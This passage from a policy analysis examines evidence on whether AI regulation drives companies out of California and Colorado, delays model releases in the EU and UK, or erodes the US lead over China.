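Opponents can reasonably reply that a company can shift its growth without moving its headquarters. The a16z letter listed Apple among the companies that had "sought refuge" from California, but Apple kept its headquarters there when it announced a $1 billion campus for 3,000 employees in North Carolina in 2021. Similarly, a hypothetical developer with 2,000 staff in San Francisco might keep its headquarters there and hire its next 1,000 people in Austin. California would lose far more than if the company had moved its registered address and 30 executives to Texas, but a count of headquarters would include only the second case.

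A company might hire elsewhere even if a state's AI law still applies to it there, because it might take the law as a sign that the state will pass others that do depend on location, such as taxes and employment rules. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition made roughly this argument when it warned that people would see SB 1047 as creating "a hostile environment for innovation".

This is plausible, but it makes the effect of any single law very hard to isolate. a16z cites Apple's North Carolina campus, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's move to Houston and Tesla's move to Austin, but these date from 2020 and 2021, before California had proposed any frontier safety rule. They show that technology companies sometimes leave California or expand elsewhere for other reasons.

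### Palantir's move from Denver to Miami

Colorado is a better example for the claim. Palantir, the state's largest public company, announced on 17 February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. It sells data analysis software that uses AI. Colorado's AI law was due to take effect four months later, and Palantir had mentioned the law as a business risk in its annual reports for 2024 and 2025, according to The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy*.

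Palantir gave no reason for the move. Bloomberg's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reports that the company announced it in a post on X that read, "We have moved our headquarters to Miami, Florida."

The case for blaming the AI law therefore rests on the timing and on one sentence in Palantir's annual report for 2025. Palantir wrote that compliance "may be difficult, onerous, and costly" and could harm its business. Denver7's *Departure of Colorado's largest public company Palantir could mean economic pain* presented "onerous and costly" as Palantir's description of Colorado's law. But the sentence refers to Colorado's law together with the EU AI Act, AI laws in states such as California, Utah and Texas, and voluntary commitments, including some that Palantir had signed.

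The sentence also comes from the part of the report where American public companies list anything that might hurt them. Palantir's list included software bugs, patent lawsuits and bribery by its own staff. The entry shows that Palantir's lawyers had noticed Colorado's law, but it is weak evidence that the law made the company move.

Colorado's 2024 law applied to developers doing business in the state, wherever they were based, so moving to Miami would not have freed Palantir from it. The move would not have freed the company from the EU's rules either.

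Other explanations are at least as likely. Palantir had faced protests in Denver, and vandalism outside its office, over its work for the federal immigration agency ICE. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that activists publicised Palantir's donations to two Colorado Democrats in Congress that February. Colorado was also discussing a graduated income tax, and Florida has no personal income tax. Palantir had already moved once, from California to Denver in 2020.

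The Common Sense Institute (CSI), which had also modelled the AI law's effect on jobs, estimated that Palantir's departure would eliminate 724 jobs in Colorado and reduce the state's economic output by $178 million a year. It assumed that Palantir had 87 employees in Denver and that the city would lose all of those jobs. The other 637 losses in the estimate were at suppliers and other businesses, about seven for every Palantir employee.

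Nobody outside the company knew how many people would leave. Governor Polis said Palantir's executives told him the company had about 500 employees in Colorado, according to The Denver Gazette. At CSI's ratio, Colorado would lose about 4,200 jobs if all 500 left and about 40 if only the five top executives did. The new headquarters was initially in a co-working space north of Miami, Bloomberg reported, which suggests that few people moved at first.

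CSI's director, Kelly Caufield, argued that the state's reputation had suffered even if most of the staff stayed. Caufield thought regulation was part of Palantir's decision and expected more companies to follow. Reputation can matter to investors, but the estimate of 724 jobs does not measure it.

Even if Colorado's AI law did influence Palantir, it regulated how AI is used, so the case provides little evidence about how companies respond to frontier safety rules such as SB 53. xAI, for example, sued to block Colorado's law in April 2026 while it was expanding in California, where SB 53 was already in force.

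The US Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit that month, and in May lawmakers replaced the law before it took effect. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) describes the replacement bill, SB 189, as a narrower framework developed by a task force the governor appointed. Companies accused of a violation would temporarily get a chance to correct it. The venture capitalist Adam Burrows called the bill "a massive improvement".

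A company can leave because of a law that has not yet taken effect, so the delays don't show why Palantir left. They do mean that no company left Colorado because complying with the 2024 law had proved too expensive. If fear of the law was a major reason companies left, departures should have slowed after May 2026, particularly among companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring.

### The 98 companies that left or bypassed Colorado

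The other evidence from Colorado is the Colorado Chamber Foundation's *2025 Relocations Tracker*, which lists 98 companies that left the state, cut back there or chose to invest elsewhere from 2019 to 2025, with at least 13,600 jobs lost. PYMNTS cited it in an article that also discussed the AI law. The foundation, which belongs to the state's chamber of commerce, compiled the list from news reports, company announcements, layoff notices and securities filings.

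Since the foundation published every entry with its date and often an explanation, anyone can sort them. The groups in the table overlap.

| Entries in the tracker | Number |
|---|---|
| Dated before May 2024, when Polis signed the AI law | 58 |
| Organisations that considered Colorado for a site but chose another state | 12 |
| Headquarters moves in 2025 that the foundation attributes to a merger or takeover | 5 |
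| Explanations that blame laws or regulation | 5 |
| Explanations that mention the AI law | 0 |

Five of the companies listed blame laws or regulation: three electricity suppliers, a property developer that complained about building rules, and Desert Harvest, which said that new laws had made it unfeasible to stay. Desert Harvest was referring to laws already in effect, so it can't have meant the AI law. Most entries give no reason, and some of those companies may have had the AI law in mind.

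The list covers all industries and includes a bull-riding league, a museum, a sauerkraut maker and several health insurers. At least two companies on it specialise in AI. Arturo, which analyses images of property for insurers, moved to Utah in December 2024, and Veritone moved its headquarters to California a year later. Palantir named AI laws in both states in its annual report. California was the second most popular destination on the list, with ten companies, behind Texas with 21.

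Some of the 98 are not really losses to other states. The Colorado Sun found that Leprino Foods, listed for a cheese plant in Texas with 600 jobs, had closed a California plant and moved its capacity to Texas. Meyer Burger, listed with 380 jobs, dropped plans for a solar factory in Colorado Springs after a major customer went bankrupt, and later closed its American business. Techstars, which invests in start-ups, moved its headquarters to New York but is restarting its programme in Boulder.

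The Colorado Chamber Foundation's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* (2026) acknowledges that companies don't always give a reason for leaving and that its list is incomplete. Many companies leave without announcing it, so the true number could be much higher. Axios' *Colorado is losing companies to rival states, report finds* reports that the chamber mainly blames environmental and labour rules.

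The foundation's analysis of securities filings is better evidence that Colorado has a problem, because it counts arrivals as well as departures. Colorado gained 36 public company headquarters and lost 70 between 2022 and 2025, a net loss of 34. Twenty of those were in 2024, the year Polis signed the AI law. That timing fits the claim, but the figure covers every industry, and a takeover can remove a headquarters from the count without anyone choosing to leave Colorado.

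Polis told The Wall Street Journal that "far more" companies were moving to Colorado than leaving, PYMNTS reported. His administration had already responded to the tracker with its own count. It said that 160 companies had chosen Colorado since 2019 with the help of a tax incentive and were expected to create 42,767 jobs, about three times the number in the tracker. But these were jobs that companies had promised, and some might have come without the incentive. Neither side's figures measure the net movement of companies or separate AI companies from the rest.

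Polis was more worried than that reply suggests. In April 2026 he and about 230 business and technology leaders signed an open letter warning that founders and investors saw Colorado as "less predictable and less competitive". Many of the signatories opposed the AI law, but The Colorado Sun reports that they also complained about restrictions on land use and the tone of political debate. Dan Caruso, an investor who often speaks for the group, said he had no plans to leave. Colorado lost 11,700 jobs in 2025, its first annual fall since 2010 apart from the pandemic, so the signatories had reason to worry about the state's economy regardless of the AI law's effect.

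## Were AI models withheld from Europe?

A company that dislikes a law can relocate or withhold its products from places where the law applies. The best-known threats to withhold products concern Europe, and they are easier to check than forecasts of lost jobs because release dates are mostly public.

### OpenAI's threat to leave

On 24 May 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, Sam Altman told Reuters that OpenAI would try to comply with it. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Altman backtracks after threatening to exit Europe over overregulation concerns* quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

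Altman apparently expected lawmakers to soften the draft. He told Reuters that it "would be overregulating" but that OpenAI had heard "it's going to get pulled back". Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained".

Fox Business attributes Altman's concern to provisions that would have required companies to disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Altman had warned of "technical limits to what's possible", and a complete list would have been nearly impossible to compile because almost everything people write online is under copyright. Dragoș Tudorache, who was leading the European Parliament's work on the draft, said the provisions were mainly about transparency and saw no reason for a company to avoid it.

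The final Act kept the disclosure duty in a form that companies could meet, requiring them to publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reviews companies' compliance as of August 2026. The published summaries rarely explained how a company kept copyrighted material out of its data, and none mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

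OpenAI stayed in Europe. It announced an office in Dublin in September 2023, and in 2026 it gave the European Commission access to a new model, according to the privacy association IAPP. In a policy paper for the EU that January, OpenAI (2026) welcomed the Commission's steps to give local companies more time to comply.

Altman's warning applied only if compliance was impossible. Compliance was possible, so the warning was not exactly a false prediction, but it does not support the claim that the AI Act drives companies away. OpenAI stayed under a law that kept a disclosure duty and also required testing and incident reports for the largest models.

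### What happened to 375 models

More often, companies stay in a market and hold back individual products. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), John Lidiard and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examined 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They counted the models that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

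| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| The same, for Meta's releases only | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the model that ranked highest at the time | 71 days, for one model | None |

Lidiard and colleagues found 68 cases in all, but this total seems to count a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. The percentages in the table come to about 41 releases in the EU and 27 in the UK, which add up to 68. So 68 out of 375, or 18%, can't be taken as the share of models that Europe missed or waited for.

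They attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, though they called this tentative and said regulation was not necessarily the only cause. Nine other cases had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. They presumably found no clear cause for the remaining three.

The study's summary does not divide the 56 cases between the EU and the UK, but the totals give a range for the EU. If regulation caused all 27 British cases, it caused 29 of those in the EU, or about 8% of all releases. If it caused every EU case, the share is 11%. So between 8% and 11% of releases probably reached the EU late or not at all mainly because of regulation.

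That is a real drawback, but these percentages count a minor variant of a model the same as a flagship. The EU had to wait for the top-ranked model only once, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 but took another ten weeks to offer it there on its own website. European developers could still build products on the model from the first day through its API, which lets other companies' software use it.

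Americans may also get some models first because all four companies are American. Lidiard and colleagues classed nine cases as non-regulatory, which partly addresses this problem. Data on delays in countries such as Japan and Brazil would also help. If a model reached Japan and France on the same late date, European law would be a less likely explanation.

Markeviciute's news article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* slightly overstates the result when it says that EU data protection rules "are stalling AI adoption". The study measured when models became available, not how many people or businesses used them. Someone in France who could not get one of Meta's models in 2024 could still use one of OpenAI's.

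### The case against data protection law

The main regulatory barrier that Lidiard and colleagues identified is the GDPR, which also seems to have reduced venture investment in Europe. The GDPR causes the most trouble when companies train models on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater obstacles than text-only models. We would expect this if privacy law were responsible, because photographs and recordings often include identifiable people.

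Meta's high rate fits this explanation too. Meta wanted to train its models on what people post on its own social networks, so privacy law affects it more directly than it affects a company without a social network.

Comparing the EU with the UK helps separate the effects of the GDPR from those of the EU's newer laws. The UK kept its version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, applies there. About 14 more releases were late or missing in the EU than in the UK. If companies decide separately about the two markets, the AI Act and the DMA can't explain much more than those 14, and missing language support must account for some of them. If companies treat Europe as one region, an EU law could also have delayed some releases in the UK.

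Lidiard and colleagues attribute the gap between the EU and the UK to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower answers about how data protection law applies to language models. Arnal, a researcher at the think tanks CEPS and Elcano, likewise blames the way the EU implements the GDPR rather than the regulation itself. Each member state has its own regulator, and the regulators sometimes interpret the same words differently.

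This evidence is weaker because public information about a delay often comes from the company responsible for it. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a product it would have launched late anyway. Davies (2024), in *Why OpenAI's Voice Mode, Meta's Llama and Apple's AI won't be coming*, reports that experts mostly blamed EU rules for that year's delays but thought the delays could also be a tactic to slow the rules down. The figure of 56 may therefore be too high.

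Lidiard and colleagues found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. But their data could hardly have shown such an effect, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and so covered only the last ten months of an eight-year period. The Commission also could not enforce those duties until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

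One small piece of evidence from the ten months is that no publicly released model in the data came late to the EU or the UK from January to May 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Delays had been falling for some time, perhaps because the companies had more experienced legal teams and more to gain from selling everywhere, or because regulators had clarified the law. The new duties did not visibly reverse this trend.

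### Stated reasons and the law at the time

Individual cases show how loosely people use "regulation" as an explanation. The table gives four products that were missing from Europe in 2024.

| Product | Missing from | Law blamed | Did it impose duties at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama | EU | Mainly the GDPR | Yes |
| OpenAI's Voice Mode | EU | AI Act | No, its first bans applied in February 2025 |
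| Apple's AI features | EU | DMA | Yes |
| OpenAI's Sora | EU and UK | European rules in general | Depends on the law |

Meta's case is the best documented. In July 2024 it said it would release a multimodal Llama model, which could work with video, audio and images as well as text, but not in the EU, because European regulation was too "unpredictable". Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* quotes the statement and notes that European companies could not use the model even though Meta was offering it elsewhere under an open licence. Meta's decision therefore harmed developers more than the wait for Claude 3 Opus did.

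The statement didn't name a law. The AI Act had no duties in force that summer, but Meta was in a dispute over the GDPR. According to Xataka On's *The EU Won't Receive Meta's Next Major AI Models*, Meta announced in June that it would train its AI on Europeans' posts, and regulators made it stop. A Meta representative complained that European regulators "take much longer to interpret existing laws" than those elsewhere. Meta planned to launch the same models in the UK, which has a very similar privacy law, so the text of the GDPR can't have been the whole problem.

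The way UK and EU regulators handled Meta supports the complaint about speed. Under the GDPR, a company can use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on people's rights. Arnal writes that the UK quickly decided Meta could rely on legitimate interest to train on its users' public posts, while the EU's data protection board took months to issue an opinion.

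Even so, the explanation is incomplete, because regulators had objected to Meta's use of Europeans' posts for training, which is separate from offering a finished model in Europe. Meta could perhaps have released a version trained without those posts. It may have feared that regulators would next object to photographs of Europeans collected from elsewhere, or it may have wanted to put pressure on regulators, and the public record is consistent with either motive.

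The delay also led to stronger protections for people whose data Meta used. Ireland's data protection regulator, the DPC, lists the changes Meta made before it went ahead with the training: more notice, an easier objection form, removal of identifying details from some data, and filters on the model's output. Any assessment should weigh these protections against the harm from the delay, though nobody has put a value on either.

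OpenAI's Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT, is a weaker case. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) says the AI Act was cited as the reason for OpenAI's delay, but in autumn 2024 the Act did not yet prohibit or require anything. A company might sensibly design a product for rules a few months away, but that would be a reaction to a coming law, like start-up founders' responses to the Commission's proposal in 2021. It would not show that the Act had kept Voice Mode off the market.

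Apple's case has nothing to do with AI safety, because the DMA is a competition law. Taylor Wessing expected all these delays to be short, but it also quoted a Meta executive who said European regulation can slow the launch of "safety and integrity tools", so a privacy rule can apparently delay a product meant to protect people.

An article in Fortune (2025) called Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the "latest casualty" of European regulation because it was unavailable in the EU and the UK. It listed Sora with Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's features, and blamed Europe's legal landscape for all of them. The AI Act can't have directly kept Sora out of the UK. Data protection law could have, but so could a shortage of computing power, one of the non-legal reasons Lidiard and colleagues found for other delays.

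Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block on ChatGPT in 2023. To get the service restored, OpenAI explained how it used people's data, gave EU users a form to object to training on their data, and added a tool to check ages, according to Fox Business. The order was again based on data protection law, and it shows that a European regulator can quickly remove a leading AI product.

### Since August 2026

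The Commission now has similar power under the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Euronews said this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

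No developer appears to have withheld a public model from the EU because of the Act in the four months since then. The nearest thing to a delay involved OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), an unsigned blog post, says that the model "didn't reach Europe at all" when it launched on 3 September. Its evidence is that OpenAI offered no option to keep customers' data in Europe, which could stop a bank or a hospital from using the model but doesn't mean the model was unavailable there. Most paying subscribers had to wait for Astra wherever they lived, because OpenAI gave it to businesses and security partners first.

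Four months without a clear case is weak evidence that enforcement is harmless. The companies in the study averaged about four releases a month, so we might expect 16 in four months. If each had the long-run 11% chance of reaching the EU late or never, the chance that all 16 would arrive on time is 0.89¹⁶, or about 15%. So four months without a case could easily have happened at the old rate of delays. Companies now release models faster than that average, which makes the lack of cases slightly more informative, but a year or two of data would be much better.

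The Commission has also used its new powers gently so far. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow such requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model, Europeans would lose access to it because of a frontier safety rule, which would be the first clear example supporting the claim.

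The Commission had hoped that the Act would help it gain access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at cyberattacks, which the company offered only to selected partners. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the notice was too short. A Commission spokesperson said that once the enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access", IAPP reported.

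ENISA got access to a later version, Mythos 5, in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Given the timing, the new powers may have helped, though Anthropic could have agreed for other reasons. ENISA's access also doesn't let European companies use the model.

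### American restrictions

The count of delays covers only public releases, so it leaves out Mythos. Developers release some of their most capable or dangerous models only to organisations they trust. Lidiard and colleagues name Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as examples from 2026. They found no delays in Europe in early 2026, but that finding does not cover some of the models that European governments most wanted.

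On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company restored both models on 1 July, after 19 days.

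The US Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on how it handles future models, and report malicious activity, but the department kept the option of reimposing them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request. Those partners were all in the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

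Lidiard and colleagues concluded that American national security concerns, rather than regulation, "may pose the greater barrier" to European access. They were right to hedge, because the export controls came after their data ended and lasted less than three weeks. They usually measured delays relative to the United States. That measure would not count the loss of Fable 5, because Americans lost the model on the same day as everyone else, but it would count the limited release of GPT-5.6 if Americans got the model first.

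Opponents of safety rules could reasonably cite the Fable order as evidence for their view. A government stopped a frontier model over worries about safeguards, and Anthropic warned that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the order relied on national security powers, and the letter gave no details of the concern. SB 53 gives California no such power. Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The episode is better evidence about the danger of sudden, unexplained orders than about the burden of publishing a safety framework.

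Regulation has delayed AI products in Europe and kept some out, mostly through data protection law, but no frontier safety rule has clearly done so yet. This evidence supports a narrower claim than opponents of regulation usually make. UK and EU regulators applied nearly the same law, the GDPR, and more models were late or missing where the regulator took longer to give developers answers. This suggests that the AI Act could also delay models if developers have to wait months for the AI Office to tell them whether a model's risk assessment is good enough.

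## Would safety rules weaken national security?

The US government cited national security when it restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Opponents of safety rules cite it too. Some argue that rules slow American companies and let China catch up. Others argue that rules discourage developers from publishing models that outsiders could check for flaws, or that compulsory disclosure reveals weaknesses and trade secrets. OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that California was the wrong government to set such rules.

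### State or federal expertise

In its August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that federal agencies are best placed to manage the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It feared that states competing for the same few specialists would "dilute the already limited expertise across agencies". It mentioned China once, when it said that clear federal rules would help the United States keep its competitive advantage. It also predicted that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation", but gave no estimate or example.

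The worry that state safety laws would draw specialists away from the federal government would not apply to a federal law with the same duties. It also looks exaggerated so far. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff to enforce the July 2025 draft of SB 53, too few to cause a federal shortage. CSIS reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed in 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as well as those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

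Senator Scott Wiener's office replied to OpenAI the same day. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would, and by early December 2026 it still had not. He also named two former defence officials who had endorsed SB 1047: Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, who had been the assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Shanahan said the bill addressed "the most dangerous, near-term potential risks" to society and national security.

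Their support shows that people with security expertise disagreed about the bill, but it isn't evidence of how much the bill would have reduced those risks or slowed developers. Wiener's claim that compulsory testing "can only strengthen our national security" goes too far, because a long enough delay could also harm security.

### What the argument about China needs

A year later OpenAI made the China argument directly. Lehane (2025), its chief global affairs officer, told Governor Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit if "inconsistent standards" burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if rules had impeded innovation in California's aerospace industry.

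In the same letter, Lehane wrote that OpenAI intended to sign the EU's code of practice, which "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". He proposed that California treat companies that signed the code as complying with its own law. OpenAI evidently found the duties tolerable but objected to facing several versions of them.

Abiri quotes a broader argument from Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it proved that President Trump was right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks said had "hamstrung" American companies. DeepSeek's success shows that China was catching up, but not that the order had slowed American companies down.

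For a safety rule to weaken American security in this way, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The rule slows American frontier developers.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down by as much.
3. The lost time is large compared with the American lead.
4. A longer lead makes the United States safer.
5. That benefit is greater than whatever protection the rule provides.

Safety rules would weaken national security in this way only if they slowed American developers. No obvious slowdown followed SB 53, but release dates could not reveal a delay that left each developer a month behind after a year. If the American lead is seven months, such a delay would remove a seventh of it, so an effect too small to detect could still matter. This shows only that the argument is possible, and anyone using it against SB 53 still needs evidence that the law caused a delay.

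### How far behind Chinese models are

Some organisations measure the gap in months, by finding which older American model a new Chinese one matches. Epoch AI, a research group, uses an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on mathematics, science, software, abstract reasoning and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cybersecurity.

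Other sources report the gap between the US and China as a percentage difference in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap has closed "almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the figure. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was published by China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

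| Source | Period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Overall capabilities | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and leading closed ones, on cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| The Next Web, from Stanford | April 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
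| ChinaTechNews, from Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | American and Chinese models | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top American and Chinese models | About 3% |

The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, scores work like chess ratings. If the leading model scores 1,500, a model 2.7% behind scores about 1,460, and people would still prefer the trailing model's answers about 44% of the time. Harder tests separate models more clearly. In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a similar scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher.

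The choice of tests also affects how far behind V4 Pro appears to be. By DeepSeek's own figures, it matched American models that were about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that no developer has seen.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world for model intelligence, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months, and that K3 was a sign this lead might have collapsed. K3 did worse on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's cyber capability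 is uncertain because it rests on a single set of 41 tasks.

By late November, opinion had shifted again. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months.

In the Bloomberg Intelligence figures, the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and was down to 6% by June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. That fits the prediction that rules let China catch up, but the gap could also have narrowed because China sped up rather than because the US slowed down. The Decoder reports that both the American and the Chinese trend lines in CAISI's cybersecurity results have been climbing since early 2025. Much of the narrowing also came before any American frontier safety rule. Abiri cites Stanford's 2025 figures, in which the American lead on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7%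 in February 2025. The lag may also have grown to nine months in November, while SB 53 was in force.

### Chips, money and copying

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. If SB 53 covered eight developers and each spent $8 million a year on a compliance team, their combined annual bill would be $64 million, or about 0.02% of the American investment. Compliance spending therefore can't determine which country leads in AI, though regulatory delays conceivably could.

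American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. DW reports that Chinese companies responded by concentrating on open models built with "good enough" technology. Abiri thinks the controls have done little to preserve the American lead, because they pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for its American competitors, although its full development costs were probably much higher. But Ahmed lists export controls among the reasons Chinese developers may now be falling behind.

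Ahmed also mentions a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Knowledge also spreads when researchers change jobs, which Abiri notes they do often, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, according to the same source. If Chinese developers depend partly on copying American ones, a rule that slowed American developers would also slow Chinese ones a little, and the American lead would shrink by less than the delay.

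### China's rules for its own developers

China also regulates its AI developers. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms with the government, pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values". California's SB 53 requires no approval before release, so China is stricter on this point.

Abiri reports that Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while Chinese regulators completed their assessment. Later applicants seem to have waited less. Eleven companies received approval within a month of the rules taking effect, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The government also softened the rules before adopting them, dropping a general licensing requirement from the draft. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's leniency may give its companies a short-term advantage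 over American and European ones.

China does regulate AI, contrary to the common picture, but its rules may still delay developers less than American rules would. Neither Lehane nor Abiri compares how many days each country's rules add to a typical release. Chinese models came much closer to American ones while China's approval system was in force, which suggests that a fairly intrusive rule need not stop a country from catching up, though they might have caught up faster without it.

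### What a lead is worth

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the argument about China on three grounds: leads in AI do not last, good rules do not slow innovation much, and racing without safeguards makes everyone less safe. Abiri argues that countries that drop their safety rules accept permanent risks for an advantage that lasts only months.

A single model may lead only briefly, but a country can stay ahead by releasing new ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so the United States has kept a short lead for years. A short lead is also easier to lose. A rule that delayed every American developer by four months would erase a four-month lead.

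Abiri's evidence that rules cause little delay is weaker. Abiri cites American drug regulation, where the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a well-funded regulator with deadlines can work faster, but a 9.9-month review would still be longer than the average American lead over China. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as "early data from AI-specific regulation", but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

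Claude Mythos is the best recent example of a lead that improved security. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and first shared it with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. According to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), this gives defenders time to prepare before open models with similar abilities appear, which the paper expects in about six months. A rule that delayed American developers by a month could shorten that period. But the period is useful only if the developer tests its model, recognises the danger and holds the model back. Safety rules are meant to encourage those steps, so the example also supports the case for regulation.

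### Open models and outside scrutiny

According to the argument about open release, developers would keep their best models closed if a law made it legally risky to publish them. Outside researchers then couldn't examine the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so they would find fewer flaws and develop fewer defences.

*A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argues that access to model weights helps people find vulnerabilities and improve the security of both open and closed models. It comes from the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and researchers that promotes open AI. The statement cites the history of open-source software, the views of 25 experts and a joint statement with more than 1,200 signatures. It also notes that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over a million times. These figures show that open models are popular, but they don't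 show how many flaws outsiders found in them.

The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* warned of a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The signatories wrote, without giving examples, that open models had been essential to safety research and to interpretability research, which studies how models work internally. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar point about transparency and flaws.

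CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a better example than any of these. DeepSeek had published the weights, which let the US government run a Chinese competitor's model on American cloud computers and check the company's claims without its help. CAISI can also test closed American models under its agreements with developers, but most independent researchers have no such agreements.

The claim that safety laws will keep models closed has less support. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no open model had yet reached SB 1047's computing threshold. In August 2024, legislators met its central request by limiting the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. They did not add the exceptions for open models that it wanted. When it later opposed New York's RAISE Act, the Alliance made a similar complaint about liability for other people's uses.

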